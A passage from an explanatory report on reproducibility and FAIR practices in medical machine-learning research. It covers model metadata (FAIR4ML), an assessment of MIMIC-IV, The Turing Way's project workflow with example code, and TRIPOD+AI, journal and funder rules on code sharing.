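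PuReGoMe, one of the paper's examples, is a collection of Python scripts and notebooks that analyses Dutch tweets from the COVID-19 pandemic. Much medical research code has the same form. PuReGoMe's developers keep the code on GitHub with an open-source licence and a detailed history, but its DOI comes from Zenodo, a research archive. The archived copy would survive if the GitHub repository disappeared.

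FAIR4RS also changed the meaning of R, so that software should be "usable (can be executed)" as well as reusable, meaning that others can understand and modify it. But the quoted phrase appears only in the general statement for R. None of the 17 numbered principles requires anyone to run the code on another computer, and none concerns whether its output matches the paper.

*Making Biomedical Research Software FAIR* reduces the 17 principles to five actions: follow standards and best practices during development, include metadata, provide a licence, share the software on a repository, and list it in a registry. Most medical code probably has no licence; Sounack and colleagues found none in about two-thirds of the prediction-model repositories they examined.

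### What a model's record should hold

A trained model has features of both data and software. Its weights resemble a dataset, but nobody can use them without code. The Research Data Alliance, an international organisation that works on data sharing, has an interest group on FAIR for machine learning because neither the FAIR principles for data nor those for software fit models directly.

*Making Machine Learning Datasets and Models FAIR for HPC* (2022) found that the sites that host models commonly lacked permanent identifiers and enough metadata. *A Survey on Metadata for Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (Gesese, Chen and colleagues, November 2025) found that each major site still had a different weakness. Zenodo assigns DOIs but has no fields for a model's architecture or training results. Hugging Face, the best-known site for sharing models, has fields for the licence and the task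 but does not make people fill them in consistently. GitHub's descriptions are mostly free text.

FAIR4ML is an attempt to describe every model in the same machine-readable format. It extends Schema.org, a vocabulary that websites use to label their contents for search engines. Castro, Garijo and colleagues published a first draft, *FAIR4ML Metadata Schema*, in June 2024. The table shows how the hospital could use FAIR4ML to describe its model.

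| Information | Entry for the intensive-care model | Field in the first draft |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A DOI and a version number | identifier, version |
| Weights | A link to the file | distribution |
| Training data | The DOI of the records, with a list of the 8,000 patients under controlled access | trainedOn |
| Test data | The same for the other 2,000 patients | testedOn |
| Results | AUROC of 0.841 ± 0.006 over five seeds | none |
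| Inputs | First-day measurements, with units and the treatment of missing values | usageInstructions |
| Intended use | Research on ranking adults in intensive care by risk of death, not decisions about treatment | intendedUse |
| Risks | Trained at one hospital, and may be less accurate elsewhere | modelRisks |
| Licence | Research use only | license |
| Dependencies | Libraries with exact versions | softwareRequirements |

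The lack of a field for results is surprising, since the score is usually what readers want first. Gesese and colleagues say FAIR4ML has terms for evaluation metrics, so a later version may have added one. Version 0.1.0 of *FAIR4ML-schema* (Castro, Garijo and colleagues, 2024) came out that October.

In *FAIR Principles Implementation in ML/AI*, Osmenaj, Sharma and colleagues (2025) used a Delphi survey to ask experts what a FAIR model needs. In a Delphi survey, the same people vote in several rounds and see feedback in between. In the first round, 67 experts rated 20 practices, and a practice made the final list if at least 60% of them strongly recommended it. Six practices passed, including a clear licence, evaluation results in the metadata, a description of the required input data, and instructions for running the model. Four more passed in the second round, when 54 experts voted: permanent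 identifiers, retrieval through those identifiers, references to dependencies, and a report of ethical considerations.

None of the ten practices is specifically about identifying the training data, which is a serious omission for medical models. A hospital that does not know which patients a model learned from cannot judge whether they resemble its own. A team that tests the model on MIMIC also needs to know whether the developers trained it on MIMIC, because if they did, the same patients could be in both the training and test data.

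FAIR4ML is far from a settled standard. In September 2025 NFDI4DataScience, a German research consortium, said its members were still creating it, and offered a tutorial with a demonstration of MLentory, a model registry that uses it. In November 2025 Gesese and colleagues compared eleven standards on five criteria. FAIR4ML got full marks for relevance to machine learning, precise meaning and agreement with the FAIR principles, but zero for adoption and maturity. No widely adopted standard covered models, datasets, results and ethical information together. Unidata's *FAIR in ML, AI Readiness, & Reproducibility (FARR) Workshop* (2025) announced a meeting in Washington in April 2026, partly to contribute to a roadmap for the field.

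### Scoring MIMIC-IV against the principles

The public entry *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024) describes version 3.1 of the database. The scores below come from checking that entry against each principle, and some are judgement calls.

| Principle | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| F1 identifier | Pass | Version 3.1 has its own DOI |
| F2 rich metadata | Pass | The entry describes the patients, the tables and the changes in each version |
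| F3 identifier in metadata | Pass | The recommended citation includes the DOI |
| F4 searchable index | Pass | Researchers can find the database through PhysioNet's catalogue |
| A1 retrieval by identifier | Pass | The DOI leads to the entry |
| A1.1 open protocol | Pass | The entry uses the ordinary web protocol |
| A1.2 login and approval | Pass | Users need an approved account, training and a signed agreement |
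| A2 lasting metadata | Pass, probably | Pages for older versions remain online |
| I1 formal language | Fail | The tables are comma-separated text, and prose explains the columns |
| I2 FAIR vocabularies | Partial | Diagnoses have standard codes, but laboratory tests have local numbers |
| I3 related data | Pass | The entry explains how to link patients to their X-rays and notes |
| R1 relevant details | Pass | The entry explains the shifted dates, the grouping of the oldest patients and the limit on recorded deaths |
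| R1.1 licence | Pass | PhysioNet has a named licence for data with controlled access |
| R1.2 provenance | Pass | The entry names the source systems and the steps from hospital records to release |
| R1.3 field's standards | Partial | The main release has its own table layout |

The evidence for A2 is indirect. The page for version 2.1 of *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2022) is still online and links to the latest version, but this does not prove that PhysioNet would keep the description of a database it had withdrawn entirely. PhysioNet is easy to find, as dkNET, a catalogue of research resources, lists it with several permanent identifiers.

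The partial score for I2 reflects a problem that has already affected users. The numbers for some laboratory tests changed by accident between versions 2.2 and 3.0, and version 3.1 restored them. In the meantime, a program that selected a blood test by its old number could have found the wrong test, or nothing, without warning. Users could have noticed the mistake more easily with published codes, which they could have looked up elsewhere.

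To protect patients, the MIMIC team removes dates of death more than a year after a patient's last discharge. R1 matters here because a researcher who didn't know this and tried to repeat a study of two-year mortality after discharge would badly undercount the deaths.

The same MIMIC-IV entry gets 13 out of 15, or 87%, if each partial score counts as half, and 80% if partial scores count as zero. An assessor who also required provenance and links to other datasets to be machine-readable could fail it on I3 and R1.2, which would reduce the score to 67%.

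The failure on I1 would be fairly easy to fix. Croissant is a machine-readable format for describing machine-learning datasets, and the NeurIPS conference requires it for new datasets. Sites such as Hugging Face can generate the description automatically, but only after someone uploads the data, which MIMIC's agreement does not allow. *Croissant Baker* (Al Attrach, Fani et al., 2026) presents a program that runs on the computer where the data are stored. It described the full 9.92 GB of MIMIC-IV in 13.3 seconds on a laptop. For other datasets, its descriptions matched reference versions on 97% to 100% of the items compared. A hospital could publish such a description while keeping patients' records private.

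### How people measure FAIRness

*An Evaluation Framework for the FAIR Assessment tools in Open Science* (2025) compared 22 tools for assessing FAIRness. Some are questionnaires that a researcher fills in, and others are programs that read a dataset's web page and return a score. One of the most popular programs, F-UJI, took 90 seconds to run, and the user then needed seven and a half minutes to understand the output. Assessing a model takes more human judgement. F-UJI does some of the 27 checks in FAIRshake's *FAIR for Machine Learning Models*, and a person does the rest.

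Samuel and Mietchen (2026), in *How did data sharing evolve in the decade since the FAIR Principles?*, collected 6.87 million biomedical articles from 2011 to 2025 and used F-UJI to score links to datasets in repositories they considered reasonably good. In this assessment, the largest of biomedical data, the 192,672 secure web links scored low, averaging 30.0 out of 100.

| Letter | Average F-UJI score |
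|---|---|
| Findable | 32.5 |
| Accessible | 37.2 |
| Interoperable | 20.4 |
| Reusable | 28.3 |

These numbers probably make the data look worse than they are. The repositories that Samuel and Mietchen classed as reasonably good included GitHub, which was among the most common destinations in the articles, and a program designed to assess datasets will find little of the information it checks for on a page of code. Links that use FTP, an older protocol for transferring files, averaged only 10.9, even though Wilkinson and colleagues had cited the Protein Data Bank's FTP server as an example of accessible data.

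Samuel and Mietchen also scored every article from 0 to 10 for how it shared data. Clinical research and public health scored lowest among the fields. This is weak evidence that health data are less FAIR, because an article that restricts access for privacy or ethical reasons gets 2 points, while one that names a repository gets at least 8. FAIR explicitly allows such restrictions.

The average score fell from 4.55 in 2011 to 3.73 in 2025, even though the share of articles with a data availability statement rose from 1.8% to 67.9%. Samuel and Mietchen attribute the fall to the growth of weak statements, such as "available on request", which 19.3% of articles contained in 2025. Part of the fall may come from the scoring. An article with no statement gets 6 points if it contains something that looks like an accession number (a code for an entry in a public database), but would get 1 point if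 its authors added that the data are available on request. Samuel and Mietchen acknowledge that their program probably mistook some gene names for accession numbers.

Different FAIR assessment tools can also give the same dataset very different scores. *AgentFAIR* (Chen and Pai, 2026) compared existing tools on 50 geographical datasets from ten repositories. The standard deviation of a dataset's scores averaged 15.0 points out of 100 and reached 30.3. Scores of 45, 55, 65 and 80, for example, have about the average spread. One reason for the differences is that the tools check for different things. *FAIR EVA* (2023) notes that F-UJI checks reusability comprehensively, while the FAIR Evaluator concentrates on interoperability. Some tools also fail to read pages that load their content with JavaScript, so a dataset can lose points because of how its website works.

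Chen and Pai built their own tool, in which language models score 13 of the principles from 0 to 3 and another model checks the evidence. On 15 datasets, it matched the majority view of human experts in 82% of 195 judgements. The experts also disagreed with each other at times, with a kappa of 0.71, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Repeated runs of the tool gave the same score for a principle 89% of the time. The sample is small and contains no medical data, but language models seem suited to this work, since much of it involves judging whether a description is good enough.

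Until FAIR assessment tools agree more closely, a single score means little without the tool's name and version. Comparing two datasets' scores from the same tool is more informative, especially if both datasets are in the same repository.

### Objections to the principles

Critics point out that data can be FAIR and still be bad. MIMIC-IV does well on the principles, but its team deliberately did not clean the records, and its entry warns of implausible values. PhysioNet provides the data "as is", without a warranty. The billing code that leaked the outcome into the fictional hospital's model would not lower its dataset's FAIR score, and the model's code could be fully FAIR and still give 0.79 instead of 0.85. *Crosswalks among stewardship maturity assessment approaches promoting trustworthy FAIR data and repositories* notes that FAIR covers only some of the qualities in older schemes for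 assessing data management. *From FAIR to AI-FAIR Metadata-First Infrastructure for AI-Enabled Science* (2026), which proposes a checklist for scientific data used in AI, warns that metadata about formats and file structure do not establish scientific validity.

The objection is correct, but Wilkinson and colleagues never presented FAIR as a test of quality. They called good data management a precondition for discovery, not a goal in itself. FAIR also makes some errors easier to catch. If the dataset fully described each column and its source, a reader could see that clerks enter the billing code after the patient dies. The objection applies more strongly to funders or journals that treat a high FAIR score as proof of good research.

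A second complaint is that the principles are vague, for example about how much metadata counts as "rich". The wording also varies between sources. GO FAIR US's *FAIR Principles* asks for an "eternally persistent" identifier, while ELIXIR-UK's *FAIR and its origins* asks only for a "persistent" one. *The challenges of research data management in cardiovascular science*, a position paper from German heart-research organisations, points out that researchers have to decide how to comply.

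Wilkinson and colleagues deliberately kept the principles general so that they would not prescribe a technology, would work in every field, and would be easy to adopt a few at a time. This makes sense for guidance, because a format that suits hospital records would not suit telescope images. It works less well for an enforceable rule, as the disagreement between the tools shows. The best solution is probably for each field to write its own specific list. For intensive-care data, that list could require units, time windows and the coding of missing values, which caused a lot of trouble when researchers tried to rebuild published cohorts.

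Complying also takes money and time. Somebody has to write the descriptions, match local codes to standard ones and keep the pages online for decades. Supporters reply that not complying costs more. Chen and Pai cite a European Commission estimate that non-FAIR data costs the EU's research economy €10.2 billion a year through duplicated work and failed reuse. That figure covers all research fields and does not show that an individual hospital would save anything. The hospital would pay for the work, while most of the benefit would go to researchers elsewhere, so funders have good reason to contribute.

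Al Attrach and colleagues' program writes a Croissant description of a dataset in seconds, compared with 15 to 30 minutes by hand. But it can only recover what is in the files, such as column names, data types and the number of rows. The fact that a Glasgow Coma Scale score of 3 in the MIMIC hospital often meant that the patient was sedated is not recorded in the files, so someone who knows how the staff worked has to write it down.

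## The Turing Way's instructions for reproducible work

The Turing Way, the handbook whose definitions this report uses, covers practical matters that the FAIR principles do not, such as how a research team can organise its files and check its code.

### Who writes the handbook

Kirstie Whitaker, a programme director at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and artificial intelligence, won funding in 2018 for a guide to reproducibility, according to *The Turing Way*, a case study by the project's programme manager (Bennett, 2024). The first chapters, published in 2019, covered version control, testing and automatic checks. According to The Turing Way's *Background*, contributors expanded the book in February 2020 into five guides, on reproducible research, project design, communication, collaboration and ethical research. Their stated goal is to make reproducibility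 "too easy not to do".

Anyone can propose a change to the handbook through GitHub, and contributors also write together at events called "Book Dashes". By August 2024 the handbook had 457 contributors and 372 subchapters. It has a CC-BY licence, so a hospital could copy a chapter into its staff manual and rewrite it, as long as it credits the source.

According to The Turing Way's *Get to Know Our Steering Committee* (2025), the Institute stopped funding the project in June 2025, which ended the paid staff roles. A steering committee and volunteer working groups took over. The Turing Way's *Did you miss us?* (2026) confirms that the project is no longer affiliated with the Institute, although The Turing Way's home page still lists the Institute as a funder. The volunteers counted 85,000 new users in 2025, held another Book Dash in May 2026, and have set up a group to look for funding.

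The latest numbered release listed in Better Scientific Software's *The Turing Way* is from April 2025. Its additions include subchapters on licences for machine-learning models and on managing data for machine learning. Volunteers may struggle to keep 372 subchapters current, and some examples are already old. The Turing Way's *Package Management Systems* pins Python 3.7.1, released in 2018, so readers are better off copying the method without the version numbers.

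### The project folder

The chapters of the guide to reproducible research can be put in an order that a team could follow, though the guide has no single numbered procedure. Suppose the researchers at the fictional hospital follow such an order with their intensive-care model.

They start with what The Turing Way calls a research compendium, a folder that holds all the digital parts of a study. It has three rules: use a conventional folder structure, keep data, methods and output apart, and specify the software environment. The team's folder might look like this:

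```
icu-mortality/
├── README.md
├── LICENSE
├── CITATION
├── Makefile
├── environment.yml
├── .gitignore
├── data_raw/
├── data_clean/
├── analysis/
│   ├── select_patients.py
│   ├── clean_records.py
│   ├── train.py
│   └── evaluate.py
├── tests/
│   └── test_cleaning.py
├── docs/
│   └── data_dictionary.csv
└── results/
```

The raw data are read-only, which prevents the common accident of overwriting them. People write the code and the documentation, and the code produces everything in `data_clean` and `results`. If a cleaning script converts temperatures from Fahrenheit to Celsius and saves them over the original file, a second run will convert them again, and a normal 98.6 becomes 37.0 and then 2.8. With a read-only original, the team can delete the cleaned file and start again.

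A Makefile lists which files depend on which, so that one command can rebuild every result. Claerbout's group used a similar method in 1992. The README should give the command to run, the hardware the team used and the expected result, such as an AUROC of 0.841 ± 0.006 over five seeds, so that someone who gets 0.79 knows that something is wrong.

### Version control

Version control software records each change to a set of files, with the date, the person and a short explanation. Most researchers use Git. The Turing Way's *Version Control* gives the main reason: code and data change during a project, and without a record it can become impossible to tell which versions produced a particular figure. The Turing Way also recommends saving one unit of work at a time. The team's history might include:

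```
a41f9c2  Exclude stays under 24 hours
7be03d8  Convert Fahrenheit temperatures to Celsius
```

If researchers record each change separately and the AUROC drops after the second one, they know which change to examine. A single entry called "updates" that covered three weeks of work would not help them much.

Git can also publish patient records by accident. The Turing Way's *Advanced Structure for Data Analysis* therefore recommends listing sensitive files in a file called `.gitignore`, which tells Git to leave them out. The team's file needs three lines:

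```
data_raw/
data_clean/
results/
```

The researchers have to write these lines before their first commit, because Git keeps tracking files it already holds. The third line follows separate advice to leave out anything the code can regenerate quickly.

### The data-management plan

A data-management plan describes how a team will store, use and share its data. The Turing Way lists six topics for such a plan. The team should write it before extracting any records and update it as the study changes.

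| Topic | Possible entry for the intensive-care study |
|---|---|
| Roles | The hospital's data manager grants access, and the lead researcher maintains the code |
| Data and documentation | One table of 10,000 stays in an open file format, with a data dictionary |
| Storage and backup | A hospital server with nightly backups and a read-only copy of the original extract |
| Preservation | The hospital keeps the records for as long as its policy requires, and the code goes to a public archive |
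| Reuse | An open licence for the code and an application form for the records |
| Costs | Server space and some of the data manager's time |

The plan prevents the loss of data and of knowledge about them. For example, the doctoral student who extracted the records may leave, and two years later another hospital may ask to check the result. If only the student knew where the original extract was, the team can't help. The plan should give at least one other person, such as a supervisor, access to the data, but limit access to personal data to people who have to work with it. These rules can conflict in a very small team, and the plan should settle how to handle that.

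### The software environment

The Turing Way shows why software versions matter with a script that divides 1 by 5. The script prints 0.2 in Python 3 but 0 in Python 2, which drops the fraction when it divides whole numbers. A team that calculated a death rate this way in Python 2 would get 0 for one death among five patients, with no error message.

The team can pin its versions with Conda, a program that installs libraries separately for each project, in a file called `environment.yml`:

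```yaml
name: icu-mortality
channels:
  - conda-forge
dependencies:
  - python=3.11.9
  - pandas=2.2.2
  - scikit-learn=1.5.1
  - pytest=8.2.2
```

Conda can also write such a file itself, listing every library the project uses on the researcher's computer. This list can include libraries that exist only for one operating system, so a file from a Windows laptop may need editing before it works on a Linux server. The short list is more portable but does not fix the versions of the libraries pandas depends on. Researchers can keep both files by running one more command.

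The Turing Way's *Capturing Computational Environments* also covers containers and virtual machines, which record the operating system too.

### Tests and automatic checks

The Turing Way's *Code Testing* warns that a single misplaced character can make a program's output entirely wrong, and gives the example of a plus sign that should have been a minus. The intensive-care team could write two tests:

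```python
from analysis.clean_records import to_celsius
from analysis.select_patients import stayed_long_enough

def test_fahrenheit_is_converted():
    assert round(to_celsius(98.6, unit="F"), 1) == 37.0

def test_exactly_24_hours_counts():
    assert stayed_long_enough(hours=24)
```

The second test would catch "more than" written instead of "at least", the mistake Claude made in the eye-disease study, but someone still has to decide whether a stay of exactly 24 hours counts.

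Training is harder to test because the result varies from run to run. The Turing Way suggests checking that the result falls within a tolerance, and notes that a correct program will sometimes fail this check. Suppose the team accepts any AUROC within two standard deviations of its mean, from 0.829 to 0.853. About one correct run in twenty will fall outside that range. Averaging four runs would halve the spread but take four times as long.

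People tend to neglect tests that they have to run by hand. The Turing Way therefore recommends continuous integration, a service that runs the tests after every change and reports failures. On GitHub, the team would add a file like this:

```yaml
on: push
jobs:
  test:
    runs-on: ubuntu-24.04
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@v4
      - run: conda env create -f environment.yml
      - run: conda run -n icu-mortality python -m pytest
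```

Running the tests on GitHub also installs the libraries on a clean computer each time. This would expose a missing dependency, or a file path that works only on one person's laptop, while the researchers still remember what they changed. The team must not send the hospital's records to GitHub, so these tests have to use invented patients. The team can retrain the model on the real records overnight on a hospital server.

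### The licence and the archived release

Without a licence, other people need permission to reuse the work. The hospital needs to decide separately how to share the code, the records and the weights. An open licence such as MIT suits the code, while the records stay under an access agreement. The weights may need a research-only licence, if the hospital can release them at all.

Finally, the team deposits a fixed version in an archive such as Zenodo or the Open Science Framework, which gives it a DOI, and cites that version in the paper:

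```
Code: icu-mortality, version 1.0.0 (a41f9c2), Zenodo, DOI 10.5281/zenodo.XXXXXXX
```

The archived copy stays available if the GitHub repository disappears, and a corrected version 1.1.0 would get its own DOI.

### Reproducible but not open

The Turing Way states that research can be reproducible even if it uses sensitive data that nobody can share. However, the opening page of its guide to reproducible research defines reproducibility as "data and code being available to fully rerun the analysis". These statements are consistent only if "available" can mean available to a few people.

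The intensive-care study could meet this standard if an independent colleague at the hospital reran the code there. Outsiders would have to trust the colleague's report, but it would be better evidence than the original team's word. Preparing for this rerun would also let an approved visitor repeat the check.

The handbook advises restricting access to the data, keeping the files out of version control and preserving them for as long as the institution requires, even if they will never be public. Streiber, Hoepel and colleagues (2025), in *Improving reproducibility of data analysis and code in medical research*, add that a team can share the code, the names and types of the variables, and instructions for requesting access. If the team releases individual records, they suggest k-anonymity, meaning that at least k people share every combination of identifying details. An average of k is not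 enough, because some combinations can still have fewer people. In the earlier example, giving only the year of admission left an average of about ten patients per combination, but with patients spread at random, nearly half of the combinations would have fewer than ten.

### How the handbook differs from FAIR

The handbook describes how to work during a project, while FAIR lists properties that a shared object should have, however it was made. The two overlap at the end of a project, because a team that has followed the steps above will have a DOI, a licence and a description of its data.

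The handbook's instructions include testing code, which the FAIR principles do not require, even in the version for software. FAIR requires the description of a dataset to stay online after the data are gone, but none of the steps above does. The closest is choosing an archive with a stated preservation policy, which covers how long the files will last but not what remains if the hospital withdraws them.

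A team can make a research compendium both FAIR and computationally reproducible. The Research Data Alliance's *10 Things for curating reproducible and FAIR research* (2022) treats these as separate qualities and gives curators advice on both.

### Whether such guidance changes what researchers do

No study seems to have measured whether people who read The Turing Way or attend its events go on to share more code, or whether their code runs more often. Bennett, who worked on the project, reports in a case study that more than ten organisations, including the NHS and NASA, have cited the handbook as an inspiration for their own working practices, and that a coding group at University College London's Institute of Health Informatics based its own handbook on it. However, an organisation can cite a handbook without its staff doing anything differently.

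There is better evidence that the end products work, since Wang and colleagues found that agents succeeded more often with refined packages than with the original code. This supports making such packages but does not show that a handbook persuades busy researchers to make them.

Streiber and colleagues write that systematic evidence is still needed even for code review, in which a colleague checks the code for problems. A randomised trial at *The BMJ* and *BMJ Open* may show whether using an open-science checklist in peer review improves reproducibility. The journals assigned 201 of 403 manuscripts to have the checklist, according to an abstract for the Peer Review Congress. By June 2025, 78 manuscripts had received a decision, and half of those were rejected. If that rate holds, only about 100 manuscripts in each group will reach the reproducibility assessment, enough to detect a large improvement,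 such as from 30% to 50%, but probably not a small one. The abstract gives no results, and a checklist at the end of a study is a much weaker intervention than training at the start.

### What a small clinical team can afford

The handbook's procedure is demanding for a doctor who does research one day a week. Its chapter on software environments lists experience with the command line as necessary and recommends an intermediate to advanced skill level. A senior research manager interviewed for *Concept Libraries for Repeatable and Reusable Research*, a study of people who work with routine health data, said the usual barrier was a lack of time to comment and document code.

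Streiber and colleagues wrote for this kind of team. They looked through the internal code archive of the Rotterdam Study, which has followed ageing and its diseases in a Dutch population since 1990. Every paper must have a folder in the archive with its data and scripts. Even so, researchers had often written code only for themselves, without headings or comments, and often had not described in detail how they chose their patients. Streiber and colleagues give no counts, so it is unclear how common these problems were. They made five recommendations as a starting point, which the intensive-care team could apply as follows.

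| Recommendation | What the team could do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Make reproducibility a priority | Reserve time for it in the timetable and the grant budget | Less time for the next paper |
| Have colleagues review the code | Give a colleague the code and the analysis plan | Hours from a second person who can program |
| Write comprehensible code | Add headings, a README, a data dictionary and library versions | Small, if done during the study |
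| Report decisions transparently | Note the reason for each exclusion beside the code that applies it | A sentence or two per decision |
| Make code and data accessible | Archive the code with a DOI and explain how to request the records | A check for patient data before release |

The Turing Way's instructions treat Git and containers as more advanced steps and do not call for continuous integration. This seems right for a team with one analyst. The analyst can deposit a copy of the folder in Zenodo on the day the team submits its paper, which preserves the published version and requires no knowledge of Git. Tests are worth writing for the few functions that could change who is in the study or what a measurement means. *Testing code*, guidance from the UK's Department of Health and Social Care, similarly recommends using tests proportionately.

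The fourth recommendation probably gives the most benefit for the least effort. Johnson and colleagues could not accurately rebuild many cohorts because exclusions were unstated, and a note such as "removed 1,204 stays under 24 hours, because the model needs a full day of data" would have answered many of their questions.

Code review is the hardest step to arrange. Streiber and colleagues suggest offering the reviewer authorship, and their checklist covers separately whether a reader can follow the code and whether the code carries out the planned analysis. In the handbook, a similar check by a peer is optional. A researcher with no colleague to ask can go through the checklist alone, but is more likely to miss problems, because someone who knows what the code is meant to do tends to assume it does that.

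## Reporting guidelines, journal rules and funder policies

Researchers can ignore The Turing Way and the FAIR principles without penalty, but journals can refuse to publish a study and funders can refuse to pay for it. Journals that require code probably receive more of it, although the evidence comes from comparisons that cannot rule out other causes. Even a strict medical journal such as *PLOS Medicine* does not require reviewers to look at the code, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) requires a plan for sharing data but not for sharing code.

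### What TRIPOD+AI requires

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items that a paper on a clinical prediction model should report. It replaces the 2015 TRIPOD checklist and covers both regression and machine learning. The developers started with 65 candidate items, put them to a Delphi survey that 170 people completed in the first round and 200 in the second, and settled the list at a meeting in July 2022. They did not consider large language models, which now have a separate guideline, TRIPOD-LLM.

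Item 18 covers open science. Two of its six parts concern funding and conflicts of interest, and the table shows the other four.

| Part | Wording | The least the intensive-care team could write |
|---|---|---|
| 18c | "Indicate where the study protocol can be accessed", or state that there is none | "We did not prepare a protocol" |
| 18d | "Provide registration information for the study", or state that there is none | "We did not register the study" |
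| 18e | "Provide details of the availability of the study data" | "The data are not available" |
| 18f | "Provide details of the availability of the analytical code" | "The code is not available" |

A protocol is a plan that researchers write before the analysis, and registration puts a dated record of the study in a public register. Together they let readers compare the plan with the paper. If the intensive-care team had planned to report the average result across five random seeds but published only the best one, readers could detect the change.

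A team can satisfy all four parts, as worded, without releasing anything. According to a footnote, the analytical code includes code for cleaning data and evaluating the model, but the checklist doesn't specify whether the code has to run, which library versions to list, what licence to use or where to store the files. "Available" could mean stored in a permanent archive or provided on request by email.

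Item 22 is stricter. It requires enough detail about the finished model for others to compute predictions for new patients, though authors may declare restrictions, such as that the model is proprietary.

Some less prominent items may do more for reproducibility than item 18. These items require authors to describe who was eligible, give reasons for omitting any data, and account for the flow of participants through the study. If the 28 teams whose cohorts Johnson and colleagues tried to rebuild had done this, their papers would have reported many of the exclusions that went unstated.

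Collins, Moons and colleagues stress that the checklist does not prescribe methods or measure quality, so a paper on a model with data leakage could comply fully. They cannot enforce it themselves, but they urge journal editors to require a completed checklist with page numbers, and funders to require applicants to plan for it.

### TRIPOD-Code

An extension called TRIPOD-Code should fill some of the gaps in item 18f. Pollard, Sounack and colleagues (2026) set out the plan in *Protocol for development of a reporting guideline (TRIPOD-Code) for code repositories*, published that February. It has five stages:

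1. The team reviews how authors of prediction-model papers share code.
2. At least 200 invited experts rate possible items in up to three rounds. An item goes forward if at least 70% of them agree with including it.
3. About 15 of the experts and the organising committee discuss the items online and vote, again with a 70% threshold.
4. The committee writes the checklist, and can revise it after researchers, reviewers and editors have tried a draft.
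5. The committee publishes it, ideally in several journals at once.

Sounack and colleagues' count of shared code was the first stage. A finished checklist does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

The planned content includes the code's library dependencies, licence, tests, structure and archiving plans. Pollard and colleagues also recommend demonstration or synthetic data when the real records have to stay private. They will treat trained weights separately because researchers often have to store them apart from the code.

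TRIPOD-Code will be a reporting guideline, so a team with no tests could presumably comply by stating that it has none. Pollard and colleagues hope that the checklist will indirectly encourage better code, which seems plausible, since few people like to report repeatedly that something is missing.

### Journal rules, from weakest to strongest

The weakest rules only encourage sharing. Data sharing is voluntary at most of BMJ's journals, according to BMJ's *Data sharing*, although editors can request confidential access to the data to verify a result. *From policy to practice*, a survey of 275 journals in ecology and evolution, found that 23.3% had no policy on code and 20.7% required authors to provide it during peer review. Vague wording can also weaken a rule that looks strict. The survey criticises terms such as "novel code", and the intensive-care team could argue that its scripts mostly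 call standard libraries and contain nothing novel.

A stricter policy is to require an availability statement. Loder, Macdonald and colleagues (2024) report in *Mandatory data and code sharing for research published by The BMJ* that Springer Nature has announced that its journals will require a statement for code but only encourage authors to release the code itself. Authors may state that their code is unavailable, or their statement may be wrong. In *Analytical code sharing practices in biomedical research*, Sharma, Ayyala and colleagues (2024) examined 453 papers from eight computational biology journals and found that 179 of the 209 with a code availability statement shared code.

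Some journals require authors to share their data or code. Since 1 May 2024, *The BMJ* has required researchers to put data from clinical trials in a public repository and to submit their analytical code for all research, which the journal publishes beside the paper. Loder and colleagues want to extend the data rule to other research, but point to unsolved problems with permissions and privacy. If the intensive-care team published in *The BMJ*, it would therefore have to share its code but not its patients' records.

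*PLOS Medicine* has a more detailed rule, which Lumbard, Cadwallader and Soper (2026) announced in *Requiring code sharing to strengthen transparency and trust in research*. Authors must release the code behind their results, with a README that describes the software environment and dependencies. If the code is on GitHub, they must also archive a copy in a permanent repository such as Zenodo. Authors who cannot release their data should still release their code, preferably with synthetic data. PLOS's *Code Sharing Guidance* applies the policy to manuscripts submitted from 22 April 2026, but Lumbard and colleagues describe 2026 as a "soft rollout", with code sharing mandatory in 2027. *PLOS Biology* introduced a similar requirement for manuscripts submitted from 1 January 2026.

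A few journals state that they may reject a paper over missing code. Sounack and colleagues quote *npj Digital Medicine* as reserving the right to "decline the manuscript if important code is unavailable". Editors of *PLOS Computational Biology* told PLOS (2023) that they reject papers for this reason, but that such rejections had not become more common, because most authors supply the code when asked.

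The strongest rule would require someone at the journal to run the code before publication. Seven journals in ecology and evolution, including *Proceedings B*, come closest, with dedicated data editors who review authors' data and code (Royal Society, 2025). *PLOS Medicine* encourages but does not require reviewers to look at the code, and holds authors responsible for its quality.

### What funders require

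Since 2023, NIH has required a data management and sharing plan from applicants whose research will generate scientific data. *Updated Elements of an NIH Data Management and Sharing Plan* (NIH, 2026) replaced the free-form plan with a short form for applications due on or after 25 May 2026. NIH staff had evaluated more than 1,100 plans and found many too long.

Most of the new questions are yes-or-no questions. Applicants state whether they will share the data behind their publications as fully as appropriate, whether they will do so by the time of publication, and whether the data will stay available for as long as the repository or journal requires. Anyone who answers "no" has up to 300 words to give a specific reason. Applicants also list the types of data they expect to produce and a repository for each, and state whether they will protect participants' privacy.

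In July, NIH's *Implementation Update* (2026) extended the form to existing awards, starting in the 2027 fiscal year. Since 1 October 2026, researchers no longer need approval before changing a plan. They can switch repositories or delay a release and tell NIH in their next progress report. NIH states that the underlying policy has not changed, but supervision is now looser.

None of the questions on the form concerns code. If NIH funded the intensive-care study, the team could name PhysioNet as its repository, explain that only approved researchers may use the records, and not share the scripts that selected the patients. The data rule might still increase code sharing indirectly. Hamilton and colleagues estimated that medical researchers who had verifiably released their data were about 42 times as likely to release code as those who had not. The estimate is very uncertain (12 to 146 times),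 and the link is probably mainly due to the same people liking to share both.

*Advancing code sharing in the computational biology community* (Cadwallader, Mac Gabhann and colleagues, 2022) lists Horizon Europe, the European Commission's research funding programme, among the policies that call for researchers to share the code related to their publications. This may be weaker than making code sharing a condition of payment.

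It is unclear how well funders' rules work in medicine. None of the 105 studies that Hamilton and colleagues combined had examined compliance with a funder's or an institution's policy.

### Whether the rules work

In 2025, 30 of 101 papers that cited only TRIPOD+AI shared code (29.7%), compared with 42 of 356 that cited only the older TRIPOD (11.8%). The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Sounack and colleagues think it may partly reflect TRIPOD+AI's item on code, which the 2015 checklist lacked, but they acknowledge that the two groups may differ in study type and journal.

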